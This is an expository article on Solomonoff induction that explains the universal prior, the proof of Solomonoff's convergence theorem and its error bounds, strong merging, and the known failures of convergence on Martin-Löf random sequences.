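# Solomonoff Induction: When an Agent's State Holds Enough Information for Its Predictions to Converge

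## Universal induction and the question of what an agent must know

Solomonoff induction, or universal induction, is a mathematical theory of prediction. An agent receives bits one at a time, without knowing what process produces them, and gives a probability for each bit before it arrives. The agent considers every hypothesis that a computer program can express. It starts by giving more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs, then shifts weight towards those that predicted the incoming bits well. The theory combines Bayesian statistics with algorithmic information theory, the study of how short a description an object can have. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue for it as a formal account of inductive reasoning in general.

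Suppose the agent has received 010101010101. Most people would bet that the next bit is 0. But a fair coin produces this string on average once in every 4,096 runs of twelve tosses, so there is some reason for doubt, and a theory of prediction should determine how much.

Ray Solomonoff, who founded the theory, proved in 1978 that if the process producing the bits follows a computable probability distribution, the agent's predictions converge to the probabilities given by that distribution. The theory's formulas take the complete record of past bits as input, but an agent may have lost part of that record. This raises the question of what information the agent must still have at the time of each prediction for its predictions to converge.

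### Measures and semimeasures

The history x is the finite string of all the bits received so far, in order. If the agent also acts, the history includes its actions. The strings x0 and x1 are the two ways to extend x by one bit, and ε is the empty string.

A probability measure μ on infinite binary sequences assigns each finite string x the probability μ(x) that the sequence begins with x. It must satisfy μ(ε) = 1 and μ(x) = μ(x0) + μ(x1). For a fair coin, every string of length n has probability 2^(−n). For a process that emits only zeros, every string of zeros has probability 1 and every other string has probability 0. The probability that a 1 follows x, written μ(1|x), is μ(x1)/μ(x). The generating measure is the measure that the agent's bits come from.

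A measure μ is computable if some program, given x and a desired precision, returns μ(x) to within that precision. For example, a coin that lands heads with probability 1/√2 defines a computable measure, because a program can calculate √2 to any desired precision. Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, give the example of a sequence whose even-numbered digits are the binary digits of π and whose odd-numbered digits are random. A computable measure therefore need not be deterministic. Some measures are not computable. If all programs are numbered, we can define θ as the number between 0 and 1 whose i-th binary digit is 1 exactly when program i eventually halts. A coin that lands heads with probability θ defines a measure, but no program can compute θ to any desired precision, because such a program would solve the halting problem.

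A function is *lower semicomputable*, sometimes called "enumerable", if a program can approximate it from below. The number θ can be approximated this way by running all the programs side by side and adding 2^(−i) to a running total whenever program i halts. The total only rises, and it approaches θ, but nobody can tell how much is still to come, since a program that is still running may or may not halt later.

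A semimeasure relaxes the two conditions on a measure to inequalities: μ(ε) ≤ 1 and μ(x) ≥ μ(x0) + μ(x1). Such objects turn up as soon as programs do the generating, because programs can stop printing. Take a machine that reads one coin flip and then does one of two things:

- on a 0, it prints 0 forever;
- on a 1, it prints a single 1 and nothing more.

The string 1 has weight 1/2, but its continuations 10 and 11 both have weight 0, because the program that contributes this weight outputs 1 and then nothing more.

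### Programs fed with coin flips

In a 1960 report, Solomonoff first tried to define a universal prior by giving a string probability 2^(−n) if its shortest description on a general-purpose computer had n binary digits. As Gács and Vitányi recount, these probabilities had an infinite sum. There are 2^n binary strings of length n, so with weight 2^(−n) each, the strings of every length add 1 to the total. Solomonoff used an ad hoc factor to fix this. *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964) gave a fuller version, with four models of induction but, according to its abstract, few rigorous results. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin gave the clean form, which uses a different kind of machine, in a 1970 paper with Alexander Zvonkin.

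A monotone Turing machine is an abstract computer with a read-only input tape, a write-only output tape, and a working tape for everything else. It moves in only one direction along the input and output tapes, so it can't change a bit after printing it. It doesn't have to halt. At each step it may read another input bit, print another output bit, or do neither.

If a fair coin supplies the input, every such machine becomes a probabilistic hypothesis about sequences. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) gives some very small machines as examples. One copies its input to its output, so it gives each string of length n the weight 2^(−n), as a fair coin does. Another ignores its input and prints zeros, so it gives every string of zeros the weight 1. A "silent" machine never prints anything, so it gives weight 0 to every string except the empty one.

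Among these machines some are universal: they can imitate any other. List all monotone machines as T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, and give each a binary code word, chosen so that no code word is the beginning of another. A universal machine U first reads a code word and from then on behaves as the machine with that code. Solomonoff's universal prior M(x), the universal semimeasure, is the chance that the output of U begins with x when coin flips supply its input. As a formula,

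M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|),

where |p| is the length of p in bits and the sum runs over the programs p that make U print x and perhaps more. To avoid counting anything twice, p includes only the bits that U has read by the time it prints the last bit of x. Solomonoff (2003), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, puts the condition in another way: drop the last bit of p, and the output no longer begins with x.

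M is lower semicomputable for the same reason as θ. A program can run all inputs side by side and add 2^(−|p|) each time some p prints x, but it has no general way to determine whether the remaining programs will print x later. M is also a semimeasure, not a measure. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) shows that, for every string x, the weights of its one-bit extensions sum to less than M(x). If a program prints a string x of length n and then continues, a slightly longer program can run it, count the output and stop after n bits. The extra length is a fixed number of bits plus the length of the shortest description of n, so programs that stop right after x always contribute a positive fraction of M(x).

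### The same prior as a weighted average

The coin-flip definition hides a Bayesian one. The chance that the first flips spell out the code word of machine Tᵢ is 2 to the power of minus that word's length. After that, U is simply Tᵢ with fresh coin flips as its input. Sorting the programs by their code words therefore gives

M(x) = w₁ν₁(x) + w₂ν₂(x) + w₃ν₃(x) + …,

where νᵢ(x) is the chance that the output of Tᵢ begins with x, and the weight wᵢ is the chance of hitting its code word. By a result that goes back to Levin, the νᵢ are exactly the lower semicomputable semimeasures (leaving aside their value at the empty string). M is thus an average over all of them. Wood and colleagues prove the converse as well: every average of this kind, with positive lower semicomputable weights that total at most one, is the coin-flip prior of some universal machine.

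The complexity K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U generate μ. The mixture is usually written with weight 2^(−K(ν)) on each semimeasure ν, and Hutter (2005) notes in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* that this version agrees with M up to a constant factor. Since no term of the sum is negative, M(x) is at least 2^(−K(μ)) times μ(x) for every string x. The convergence theorem depends on this inequality, which is called dominance.

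M combines infinitely many hypotheses, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose "0 and 1 alternate, starting with 0" has a program of 10 bits and "fair coin" has a program of 5 bits (both lengths are invented). Before any data, the coin hypothesis outweighs the alternating one by 32 to 1. After 010101010101, the alternating hypothesis has weight 2^(−10) × 1, and the coin hypothesis has weight 2^(−5) × 2^(−12) = 2^(−17). The alternating hypothesis now outweighs the coin by 128 to 1, and the probability that the next bit is 0 is 128.5/129, or about 0.996.

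### Why the class includes semimeasures

The average includes defective measures because no program can list the computable measures alone. Suppose a program could list them as ν₁, ν₂, ν₃ and so on. Averaging them with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on would yield a computable measure ξ. A program could then build a sequence by calculating, at each step, the probability ξ assigns to each possible next bit and choosing a bit whose probability is below two-thirds. ξ would give the first n bits of this sequence a probability below (2/3)^n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. But since a program produces the sequence, the measure that puts all its weight on it is computable and must appear in the list, say at place j. ξ would therefore give the first n bits a probability of at least 2^(−j), however large n is. This contradicts the first bound, so no such list exists. Hutter (2003), in *On the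 Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, states a stronger result: no computable semimeasure dominates all computable measures.

Monotone machines, by contrast, are easy to list. A program can write out every possible machine description in order without checking which machines will keep printing, which no program could check in general. Solomonoff gives this reason for a parallel choice in a related prediction problem. The list therefore includes machines that stop printing, so the class becomes one of semimeasures. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) describes the move to semimeasures as an escape from diagonalisation, the technique of building a sequence to defeat a given predictor. The construction above needs the predictor's probabilities to a known precision, but a program can only supply lower bounds for M.

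The wider class contains no new probability measures, though. Hutter points out that every lower semicomputable measure is computable. Its values on all strings of length n sum to one, so lower bounds on the values of all the other strings give an upper bound on the value of a given string x. The widening therefore adds only semimeasures whose values sum to less than one at some length. The process that produces the bits is still assumed to have a computable measure.

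Missing weight is awkward for an agent that has to state probabilities, because M(0|x) and M(1|x) sum to less than one. Solomonoff's remedy was to rescale at each step. The normalised universal prior P starts from P(ε) = 1 and continues with

P(xa) = P(x) · M(xa) / (M(x0) + M(x1)),

where a is 0 or 1. If M(x) is 0.10, M(x0) is 0.06 and M(x1) is 0.02, the raw predictions are 0.6 and 0.2, with 0.2 unaccounted for; the normalised ones are 0.75 and 0.25. Levin was content with the semimeasure, and Gács and Vitányi report that Solomonoff kept up a long technical argument with Levin and the logician Robert Solovay over the point. Normalising has a cost. M is at least lower semicomputable, but P is not even that, as *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) notes. A program can still produce a series of guesses that tends to P(x), but the guesses may overshoot as well as undershoot.

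### What depends on the machine

Everything so far assumes one universal machine, but there are infinitely many. Let U and V be two of them. Some fixed string of c bits makes V imitate U, so any program for U becomes a program for V when prefixed with those c bits. The complexity of μ on V is therefore at most c bits more than on U, and V's prior for any string is at least 2^(−c) times U's. The same holds in the other direction with another constant. Neither constant depends on μ or on x, so the choice of machine stops mattering in the long run, although it can matter a great deal while the history is short.

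Solomonoff defended the prior by arguing that inputs of equal length should be equally probable when there is no reason to prefer one to another, and that Occam's razor favours the hypothesis with the shortest description. Sterkenburg (2015), in *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability*, shows that both arguments depend too heavily on the fair coin. Replacing the coin with any computable source that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability yields exactly the same class of priors, provided the universal machine can vary to suit. With a heavily biased coin, a long input can be more probable than a short one, and two inputs of equal length can differ enormously in probability. Sterkenburg concludes that the link with simplicity is partly an artefact of one way of writing the definition. A weaker link remains, because infinitely many positive weights that total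 at most one must become arbitrarily small, so any such prior has to disfavour all but finitely many hypotheses. The choice of machine determines which ones it favours.

### World, measure and state

The world, the generating measure and the agent's state are distinct, though easily confused. Suppose a device prints the sequence described by Gács and Vitányi, with digits of π in the even places and coin flips in the odd ones. Ana sees only the odd places, Ben sees only the even ones, and Cleo sees the whole tape. All three live in the same world, but Ana's generating measure is that of a fair coin, Ben's puts probability 1 on the digits of π, and Cleo's alternates between the two. Replacing the coin with a detector of radioactive decay that clicks half the time would change the world but leave all three measures the same.

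So the world induces the generating measure μ on one agent's observations, and μ depends on where the agent is and what it can sense. Wood and colleagues, like much of the literature, call the measure the "environment", which makes this step easy to overlook. The step matters because universal induction is about μ rather than the world behind it. Ana could not learn from any history, however long, whether the device contains a coin or a detector, and K(μ) may be tiny even for an agent in a very complicated world.

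An agent's state is whatever it holds at a given moment and can base its next prediction on. If Cleo remembers the full history x, she can count how many digits have gone by, and M(1|x) is a definite number for her, though no program can calculate it exactly. If she keeps only the last ten bits, she may no longer be able to tell whether a coin flip or a digit of π comes next, even though the tape and her generating measure are unchanged. A counter would have been enough if she had already known how the device works. Without that knowledge, she needs the full record to find out, and M(1|x) takes all of x as its input. The standard theory provides this record by assuming that the agent's state contains the whole history. The physicist Markus Müller's *Law without law* (2017) builds on the same mathematics but starts from the state alone and assumes no external world.

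## Why universal predictions converge

Solomonoff's 1978 theorem compares two numbers at each step: the probability M(1|x) that the universal prior gives to a 1 after the history x, and the probability μ(1|x) under the generating measure. The difference between them is the prediction error at that step. The theorem has four premises:

1. The observations come from μ, so each string x is the beginning of the sequence with probability μ(x).
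2. μ is a computable measure.
3. Each prediction takes the whole history as its input.
4. The predictor is M itself, not an approximation to it.

If all four hold, the squared errors have a finite expected total:

Σ E[(M(1|x) − μ(1|x))²] ≤ ½ · K(μ) · ln 2.

The sum runs over all steps, x is the history just before each step, and E is the average over sequences, weighted by their probability under μ. It follows that the error tends to zero with μ-probability one. The bits need not be independent, and the process may change over time, as long as μ is computable.

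The bound is exact when M is an average that weights each semimeasure ν by 2^(−K(ν)). For the coin-flip version, Hutter adds a constant that depends on the reference machine but not on μ. The worked figures below omit this constant.

### The proof

The proof starts from dominance: M(x) is at least 2^(−K(μ)) times μ(x) for every string x. Rearranging and taking logarithms gives

ln(μ(x)/M(x)) ≤ K(μ) · ln 2

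for every x that has positive probability under μ. The log-ratio on the left may rise as the history grows, but it can't pass this ceiling. Since the ceiling applies to every such string, it also applies to the average over all strings of length n. Dominance needs premise 2, because the weighted average contains a term for μ only if μ is in the class. It also needs premise 4, because no computable predictor dominates every computable measure.

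The chain rule of probability then splits the log-ratio into steps. The probability of a three-bit string is

μ(x₁x₂x₃) = μ(x₁) · μ(x₂|x₁) · μ(x₃|x₁x₂),

and M factorises in the same way. The logarithm of the ratio is therefore a sum with one term per bit, and the term for a bit a that arrives after the history x is ln(μ(a|x)/M(a|x)). This is where premise 3 comes in. The agent's successive predictions multiply to M(x₁…xₙ) only if each of them is conditional on all the bits before it. If an agent looked only at the last ten bits, its predictions would multiply to some other distribution, and dominance would put no floor under that one.

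A single term can be negative, since M sometimes gives the bit that arrives a higher probability than μ does. By premise 1, however, a 1 follows x with probability μ(1|x), so the expected value of the term is

d(x) = μ(0|x) · ln(μ(0|x)/M(0|x)) + μ(1|x) · ln(μ(1|x)/M(1|x)).

This quantity is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, between the two predictions. It is never negative and is zero only when they agree. Its expected total over all steps is at most K(μ) · ln 2, however long the sequence runs.

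Pinsker's inequality converts divergences into squared errors. For bits, it states that d(x) is at least twice the square of the error. To see why, write y for μ(1|x) and z for M(1|x), and suppose for the moment that M(0|x) is 1 − z. Hold y fixed and consider d − 2(y − z)² as a function of z. It is zero at z = y, and its slope is

(z − y) · (1/(z(1 − z)) − 4).

Since z(1 − z) is never more than 1/4, the second factor is never negative. The function therefore falls until z reaches y and rises afterwards, so it is never below zero. M is only a semimeasure, so M(0|x) is smaller than 1 − z, but this makes the divergence larger, so the inequality still holds. The argument needs μ(0|x) and μ(1|x) to sum to one, which is why premise 2 requires a measure. Halving the bound on the total divergence gives the bound on the total squared error.

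The remaining step is to show that the errors tend to zero. The squared errors along any one sequence have a sum, which may be infinite. The average of this sum over all sequences is finite, so the sequences on which it is infinite have probability zero. On all other sequences, the squared errors must tend to zero, and so must the errors themselves. This step uses premise 1 again because the probabilities are those given by μ. The result is convergence with probability one, which is weaker than convergence on every possible sequence.

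The same proof works for P, the normalised prior. Hutter notes that rescaling never lowers the value assigned to a string, so P(x) is at least M(x) and P has the dominance property too.

The mixture of two hypotheses from the previous section shows how loose the bound can be. "Fair coin" started with 32 times the weight of "0 and 1 alternate". If the sequence does alternate, the true hypothesis has 1/33 of the initial weight, so the log-ratio can't exceed ln 33, or about 3.50, and the squared errors can't total more than 1.75. Before the first bit, the mixture gives the correct symbol a probability of 0.515 instead of 1, an error of 0.485. The next errors are 0.471, 0.444, 0.4, 0.333 and 0.25, and after that each error is little more than half of the one before. Their squares add up to about 1.03. The log-ratio does rise to 3.50, so the gap between 1.03 and 1.75 comes entirely from Pinsker's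 inequality.

### The size of the total error

The factor of one half appears in only some of Hutter's papers. In *Error Bounds for Universal Solomonoff Sequence Prediction* (2000), Hutter gives the bound as ½ · ln 2 · K(μ), up to a constant, and credits it to Solomonoff's 1978 paper. In *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, he proves a bound for any finite alphabet that lacks the half, because it sums the squared errors for all possible next symbols. With two symbols whose probabilities sum to one, an error in the probability of a 1 comes with an error of the same size in the probability of a 0. The sum therefore counts each squared error twice, and the two bounds agree.

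If the shortest program for μ has 100 bits, the total divergence is at most 100 × 0.693, or 69.3, and the expected sum of squared errors is at most about 34.7. Each error above 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to that sum, so the expected number of steps with such an error is at most 34.7/0.01, or about 3,470, even in an infinite sequence. For errors above 0.01, the limit is a hundred times higher, about 347,000.

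These are averages, and an unlucky sequence can exceed them. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds a hundred times its average with probability at most 1%, so with 99% probability there are no more than about 347,000 steps with an error above 0.1. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) cites a much sharper result, which measures the error at each step by the squared Hellinger distance, the sum of the squared differences between the square roots of the two predictions' probabilities. The total of these distances exceeds K(μ) · ln 2 by more than c with probability at most e^(−c/2). For the normalised predictor P, the squared error in the probability of a 1 is never more than this distance. If K(μ) is 100 bits, then with 99% probability P has an error above 0.1 at no more than about 7,850 steps.

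None of these bounds limits when the errors occur. As Hutter points out, if the errors only got smaller, a finite total would mean that they shrink faster than 1/√t, where t is the step number. But they can rise again after a long stretch of small errors, so the theorem gives no guarantee about any particular step.

Different weights could not improve the bound by much. If a weighted average gives the true measure μ the weight w, the argument above limits the total divergence to ln(1/w), so a larger weight gives a smaller bound. Hutter shows that if a short program can approximate the weights from below, none of them can exceed 2^(−K(μ)) by more than a constant factor. A weighting can favour one particular μ by a large factor only if the program that specifies the weighting is long.

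Hutter mentions a counting argument that, for most μ, no method can avoid making a number of errors proportional to K(μ). For example, there are 2^k deterministic worlds that each print a different string of k bits and then zeros forever. Whatever a predictor guesses for any of the first k bits, the guess is wrong in half of the worlds that fit the history so far. Averaged over all the worlds, it therefore gets k/2 of those bits wrong. Most of these worlds have a complexity close to k, because there are too few short programs to produce them all.

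### Counting wrong guesses

An agent may have to name the next bit instead of giving a probability for it. Suppose it always names the bit to which M gives the higher probability, and suppose μ is deterministic, so that it puts probability 1 on a single sequence. The weight of the true hypothesis after a history x, as a share of the whole average, is

2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x)/M(x).

Before any data arrives, the true hypothesis μ has a 2^(−K(μ)) share of M(x), and this share can never exceed 1. Along the true sequence μ(x) is always 1, so the share changes only because M(x) falls. If the agent guesses wrong, the bit that arrived had a probability of at most 1/2 under M, so M(x) falls by at least half and the share at least doubles. A correct guess never lowers the share. The share can therefore double at most K(μ) times, so the agent makes at most K(μ) wrong guesses. If the shortest program for the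 world has 100 bits, the agent is wrong at most 100 times, even if the sequence goes on forever.

For deterministic worlds, Hutter also derives a stronger bound, which limits the sum of the errors in probability instead of the sum of their squares. The error at each step is 1 − a, where a is the probability M assigns to the bit that arrives. This is at most −ln a, and the values of −ln a add up to at most K(μ) · ln 2, so the errors do too. For a 100-bit world, the total is at most 69.3, so an error above 0.1 can occur at no more than 693 steps. This figure involves no averaging, because only one sequence can occur.

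In a random world, even an agent that knows μ keeps guessing wrong. Against a fair coin it is wrong half the time. The useful comparison is between the number of wrong guesses an agent makes with the universal prior and the number L that an agent with full knowledge of μ would make. Hutter proves that the expected difference is at most

2D + 2√(L · D),

where D is the total divergence and L is an expected number too. D is again at most 69.3 if K(μ) is 100 bits. By the time the informed agent has made 10,000 wrong guesses, the other has made at most about 1,800 more, or 18%. At a million wrong guesses, the difference is at most about 16,800, or 1.7%. The limit on the difference keeps growing, but more and more slowly than L. The result also covers situations in which some mistakes cost more than others, as long as the cost of a single prediction lies between 0 and 1 and the agent always picks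 the option with the lowest expected cost.

### A sequence of ones

The simplest test is a world that emits only ones. Its program is very short, so M(1|1ⁿ), the predicted probability of another 1 after a string of n ones, approaches 1 quickly as n grows. Hutter proves that the probability of a 0, M(0|1ⁿ), stays between two constant positive multiples of 2^(−K(n)) for every n, where K(n) is the length of the shortest program that prints n and stops.

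The construction that showed M to be a semimeasure and not a measure also shows that the probability can't be much smaller. Every program that prints at least n ones has a corresponding program, longer by K(n) bits plus a constant, that prints n ones and then a 0. Therefore M(0|1ⁿ) = M(1ⁿ0)/M(1ⁿ) is at least a constant times 2^(−K(n)).

The upper limit depends on a sequence having at most one first 0. A sequence can therefore begin with at most one of the strings 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on, so their weights under M add up to at most 1. A program can also approximate each weight from below. By a general result about K, any list of weights with these two properties stays below a constant times 2^(−K(n)). Dividing by M(1ⁿ) changes only the constant, because the short program that prints ones forever keeps M(1ⁿ) above a fixed positive number.

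Pierre-Simon Laplace's older rule gives a 0 the probability 1/(n + 2) after n ones. Laplace applied it to the sunrise. Assuming that the sun had risen every day for 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, he put the chance that it would fail to rise the next day at 1 in 1,826,215. For most n, 2^(−K(n)) is at most 1/n, so the probability M gives a 0 is roughly the same as under Laplace's rule or lower. The two differ sharply over whether the ones will continue forever. Under Laplace's rule, the probability that the next k bits are all ones is (n + 1)/(n + k + 1), which falls to zero as k grows. The rule therefore gives an endless run of ones probability zero after any amount of evidence, while the probability under M approaches 1 as n grows.

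The probability of a 0 falls unevenly because K(n) rises unevenly. A typical number with 1,001 binary digits has no description much shorter than its digits, so K(n) is about 1,000 or a little more. But 2^1000 also has 1,001 binary digits, and its complexity is only a few dozen bits on any reasonable machine, because a short program can compute it by raising 2 to the power 1,000. M therefore gives a far higher probability to a 0 after exactly 2^1000 ones than after a typical number of ones of about that size. The probability has a smaller peak at every number with an unusually short description. Only a limited number of peaks can be high, because the values of 2^(−K(n)) for all n add up to at most 1.

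Hutter concedes that this looks odd but argues that it isn't completely absurd. Engineers expected software to fail on 1 January 2000 because of the form of the date, and the number of cells in an early embryo follows the powers of two. Nothing special happens on most such occasions, but because the total is finite, M can't assign too much probability to special events for long. The peaks also depend on knowing n exactly. Nobody knows exactly how many times the sun has risen, so an agent predicting the next sunrise has to average over the possible values of n, which smooths the peaks away.

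## What convergence establishes and what it leaves open

Laplace's rule and the universal prior both learn to predict the next bit of an endless run of ones, but only the universal prior ever gives the whole run a positive probability. Both converge in the sense of Solomonoff's theorem, which concerns only the next bit, so an agent can converge in this sense and still be badly wrong about the distant future.

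### Forecasts of the whole future

Statisticians call it merging of opinions when two forecasters' probabilities converge as both see the same data. Weak merging means that they come to agree about the next observation, while strong merging means that they come to agree about every event at once, including events that no finite string can confirm, such as "all bits from now on are ones". The usual measure of disagreement is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two forecasters' probabilities for the same event.

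Weak merging extends to any fixed horizon, so if forecasts of the next bit converge, forecasts of the next hundred bits do too. It does not extend to horizons that grow with the data. For example, after n ones, Laplace's rule assigns a probability of only 1/2 to the next n + 1 bits all being ones, however large n is.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins found a condition for strong merging in 1962, which Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025) recount in *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures*. A forecaster merges strongly with μ, with μ-probability one, if every event it gives probability zero also has probability zero under μ. The normalised universal prior P meets this condition for every computable μ because, by dominance, P(x) is at least 2^(−K(μ)) times μ(x) for every string x, and this inequality extends to all events. P's forecasts of the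 whole future therefore become accurate in the long run, which is more than Solomonoff's theorem states.

The run of ones shows how dominance leads to convergence. P(1ⁿ) falls as n grows, but it can't fall below 2^(−K(μ)), so it tends to a positive limit L. L is the probability that P initially gives to an endless run of ones. After n ones, that probability has risen to L/P(1ⁿ), which tends to 1. Laplace's rule gives n ones the probability 1/(n + 1), which tends to zero, so it gives the endless run probability zero. For a random μ, the corresponding quantity is the ratio μ(x)/P(x), which settles at a positive limit with μ-probability one. Once the ratio has nearly settled, μ and P must give similar probabilities to any future event, because a large difference would imply that the ratio still had a good chance of changing.

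Strong merging also means that two agents who use different universal reference machines will eventually make nearly the same predictions. Their predictions may differ widely at first, but both merge with μ and therefore with each other. Huttegger and colleagues use results of this kind to answer the objection that Bayesian conclusions depend on arbitrary priors. Their answer holds only if the priors share some basic assumptions about the process from the start.

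Guessing well requires much less than merging. If a coin shows 1 with probability 1/3 and an agent is convinced that the probability is 1/4, the agent will always guess 0. Someone who knew the true probability would do the same, so both would make the same number of mistakes. Matching an informed guesser therefore does not show that an agent's probabilities are right.

### Random sequences on which predictions fail

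Solomonoff's convergence holds with μ-probability one, so it can fail on a set of sequences with total probability zero. When a fair coin generates the bits, every infinite sequence has probability zero, so the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence on any particular one. The exceptions include atypical sequences, such as tails forever, but the theorem doesn't rule out more typical ones.

Per Martin-Löf gave a precise definition of a freak sequence in 1966. A Martin-Löf test is a program that lists a set of strings for each level n = 1, 2, 3, …. The probability under μ that a sequence begins with one of the strings at level n must be at most 2^(−n). A sequence fails the test if, at every level, it begins with one of the listed strings. For a fair coin, one simple test lists only the string of n zeros at level n, and only the infinite sequence of zeros fails it. Sequences that violate the law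 of large numbers fail other tests. A sequence is Martin-Löf random with respect to μ if it passes all such tests. There are only countably many programs, and the sequences that fail any one test have probability zero, so the random sequences have probability one.

Levin found an equivalent definition in terms of the universal prior, under which a sequence is random if there is a constant c such that M(x) ≤ c · μ(x) for every prefix x of the sequence. Dominance gives a bound in the other direction, so the ratio M(x)/μ(x) stays between two positive constants on a random sequence. For the predictions to converge along the sequence, the factor by which this ratio changes from one bit to the next must approach 1. The two bounds don't guarantee this, because they allow the ratio to fluctuate forever.

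A standard textbook stated that M converges on every random sequence. Hutter (2003), in *An Open Problem Regarding the Convergence of Universal A Priori Probability*, asked whether this was true. Hutter and Muchnik (2006), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, answered that the published proof was wrong and that some universal priors fail to converge on some random sequences.

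Their construction starts from any universal M and builds a sequence α one bit at a time. The n-th bit is 0 if M gives the string so far, with 0 appended, a weight of at most 2^(−n), and 1 otherwise. If the bit is 1, the string ending in 0 has a weight of more than 2^(−n). The two possible extensions have a combined weight of at most 2^(−n+1), so the string ending in 1 has a weight of less than 2^(−n). Either way, M gives the first n bits of α a weight of at most 2^(−n), which is their probability under a fair coin. α is therefore random by Levin's definition, with c = 1.

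The next step is to build a hypothesis ν that predicts α badly without losing weight. Let ν(x) be the probability that an infinite sequence of fair coin flips begins with x and comes before α in dictionary order, with 0 before 1. No program can compute α, but as a program raises its lower bounds on M, its approximations to α only move later in this order. The program can therefore approximate ν from below, so ν is one of the hypotheses that M averages over.

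Now take a place where α has a 0 followed by a 1, and let n be the position of the 0:

- Any sequence that agrees with α before position n but has a 1 there comes after α. So ν gives the 0 probability 1, when the correct value is 1/2.
- Any sequence that agrees with α up to and including position n but has a 0 at the next position comes before α. So ν still gives the first n bits a weight of at least 2^(−n−1), while M gives the first n − 1 bits at most four times that.

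Hutter and Muchnik then mix ν and M, with weights 8/9 and 1/9. The mixture is universal because it contains a fixed share of M. At each of these places it gives the 0 a probability of at least 2/3. The pattern 01 makes up a quarter of adjacent pairs in a random sequence, so the mixture keeps making an error of at least 1/6 on about every fourth bit, no matter how long the sequence runs.

This mixture gives ν an enormous weight. Hutter and Muchnik's second proof needs only an arbitrarily small share of a misleading hypothesis, but it doesn't determine whether the original prior or the contaminated one fails. Lattimore and Hutter (2013) proved in *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff's Mixture* that every weighted average over all lower semicomputable semimeasures fails on some sequence that is random for a fair coin. That includes the coin-flip prior of every universal machine. They also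 found that the missing weight doesn't vanish on α, because at every 0 in α, M's probabilities for the two possible bits sum to less than 1 by at least a fixed amount. In *Limits of Solomonoff Induction*, Saarinen (2025) extended both Hutter and Muchnik's convergence failure and the persistence of missing weight from the fair coin to any computable measure that keeps the probability of each next bit at least some fixed distance from 0 and 1.

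The failures have probability zero, so an agent whose bits come from μ needn't expect to meet one. But they show that M can fail to predict a sequence well even if the sequence passes every computable test for having come from μ. A computable forecaster whose errors have a finite expected total can't fail this way. A program can add up its errors along each sequence and list, at level n, the strings on which the sum exceeds 2^n times the expected total. By Markov's inequality, this is a Martin-Löf test. A random sequence passes it, so the errors along that sequence have a finite sum. No program can carry out this test on M, because none can calculate M's errors.

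Huttegger and colleagues used this observation to describe randomness exactly. They consider every computable forecaster ρ that gives each string a positive probability and for which the expected value of ln(μ(x)/ρ(x)) stays bounded as x grows. A sequence is random with respect to μ exactly when, for each such ρ, the divergences between the next-bit predictions of μ and ρ along the sequence have a finite sum. Nobody has found a comparable description of the sequences on which M itself converges. Lattimore and Hutter cite a proof by Kenshi Miyabe that every universal M converges to the fair coin's probabilities on the 2-random sequences, which pass even tests that use a solution to the halting problem. M also converges on some sequences that aren't random at all.

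Hutter and Muchnik found a predictor, W, that converges on every random sequence. W is an average over the computable measures and a restricted set of near-measures. To build it, they cut off each hypothesis whose total weight stays below one, so that it gives zero to all sufficiently long strings. Hypotheses like ν then drop out after finitely many bits. W is still lower semicomputable and still dominates every computable measure, but it isn't universal, because it doesn't dominate every semimeasure in the wider class. It also gives hypotheses smaller weights in the average than M does. For the k-th hypothesis in the list, the bound on the expected total error grows in proportion to k, compared with log k for M. An agent that wants guaranteed convergence on every random sequence must therefore give up the universal prior.

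### Worlds that no observation can separate

All these forms of convergence concern probabilities of observations. None requires the agent to find out what produces them.

Two boxes can print bits with the same probabilities through different mechanisms. The first repeatedly tosses a coin whose bias was drawn at the start from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The second contains an urn that starts with one ball marked 0 and one marked 1. At each step, a mechanism draws a ball at random, prints its mark, and returns it with another ball of the same kind. Each draw changes the chances of the next, whereas past tosses have no effect on the coin. Each box has a probability of 1/12 of printing 110 as its first three bits. For the coin, this is the average of θ²(1 − θ) over all biases θ, which is 1/3 − 1/4. For the urn, it is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4. The boxes also agree on every other string,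 because after k ones in n bits, the probability that the next bit is 1 is (k + 1)/(n + 2) for both, which is Laplace's rule.

The same holds for any process and an exact simulation of it. Suppose an agent records each night whether a planet is visible, and random cloud sometimes hides it. In another world, a computer calculates the orbit, draws the clouds from a random source with the same statistics, and sends the agent the resulting bits. The two worlds induce the same measure on the agent's observations, so μ₁(x) = μ₂(x) for every history x. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds between the worlds by μ₁(x)/μ₂(x), which is always 1, so the agent's observations never change the odds.

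If, for illustration, the shortest program for the planet has 1,000 bits and the shortest for the computer and its simulation has 1,050, the prior odds are 2^50 to 1 in favour of the planet. A million years of observation would leave those odds unchanged. The preference comes entirely from the prior, and a reference machine with a built-in simulator could reverse it. This makes no difference to prediction, since both programs contribute to M through the same measure μ. But an agent that wants to know whether there is a planet has to assume that shorter programs are more probable, and the convergence theorem does not support that assumption.

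Even hypotheses with different measures can become impossible to tell apart. Suppose a fair coin generates the bits, but under a rival hypothesis a 1 has probability 2/3 until the first 0, after which the coin is fair. If the sequence begins 1110, its probability is 8/81 under the rival and 1/16 under the true hypothesis, so the data shift the odds towards the rival by a factor of 128/81, or about 1.58. After that 0, the two hypotheses make identical predictions, so the odds never change again and the agent may permanently favour the wrong account of how the sequence began, even though it predicts correctly.

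### When the errors become small

The bound on total error does not limit how late a large error can occur. A world that prints 10^100 zeros and then ones forever has a short program, so the total error must be modest. But an agent that has successfully predicted zeros for 10^100 steps will almost certainly be wrong at the next step.

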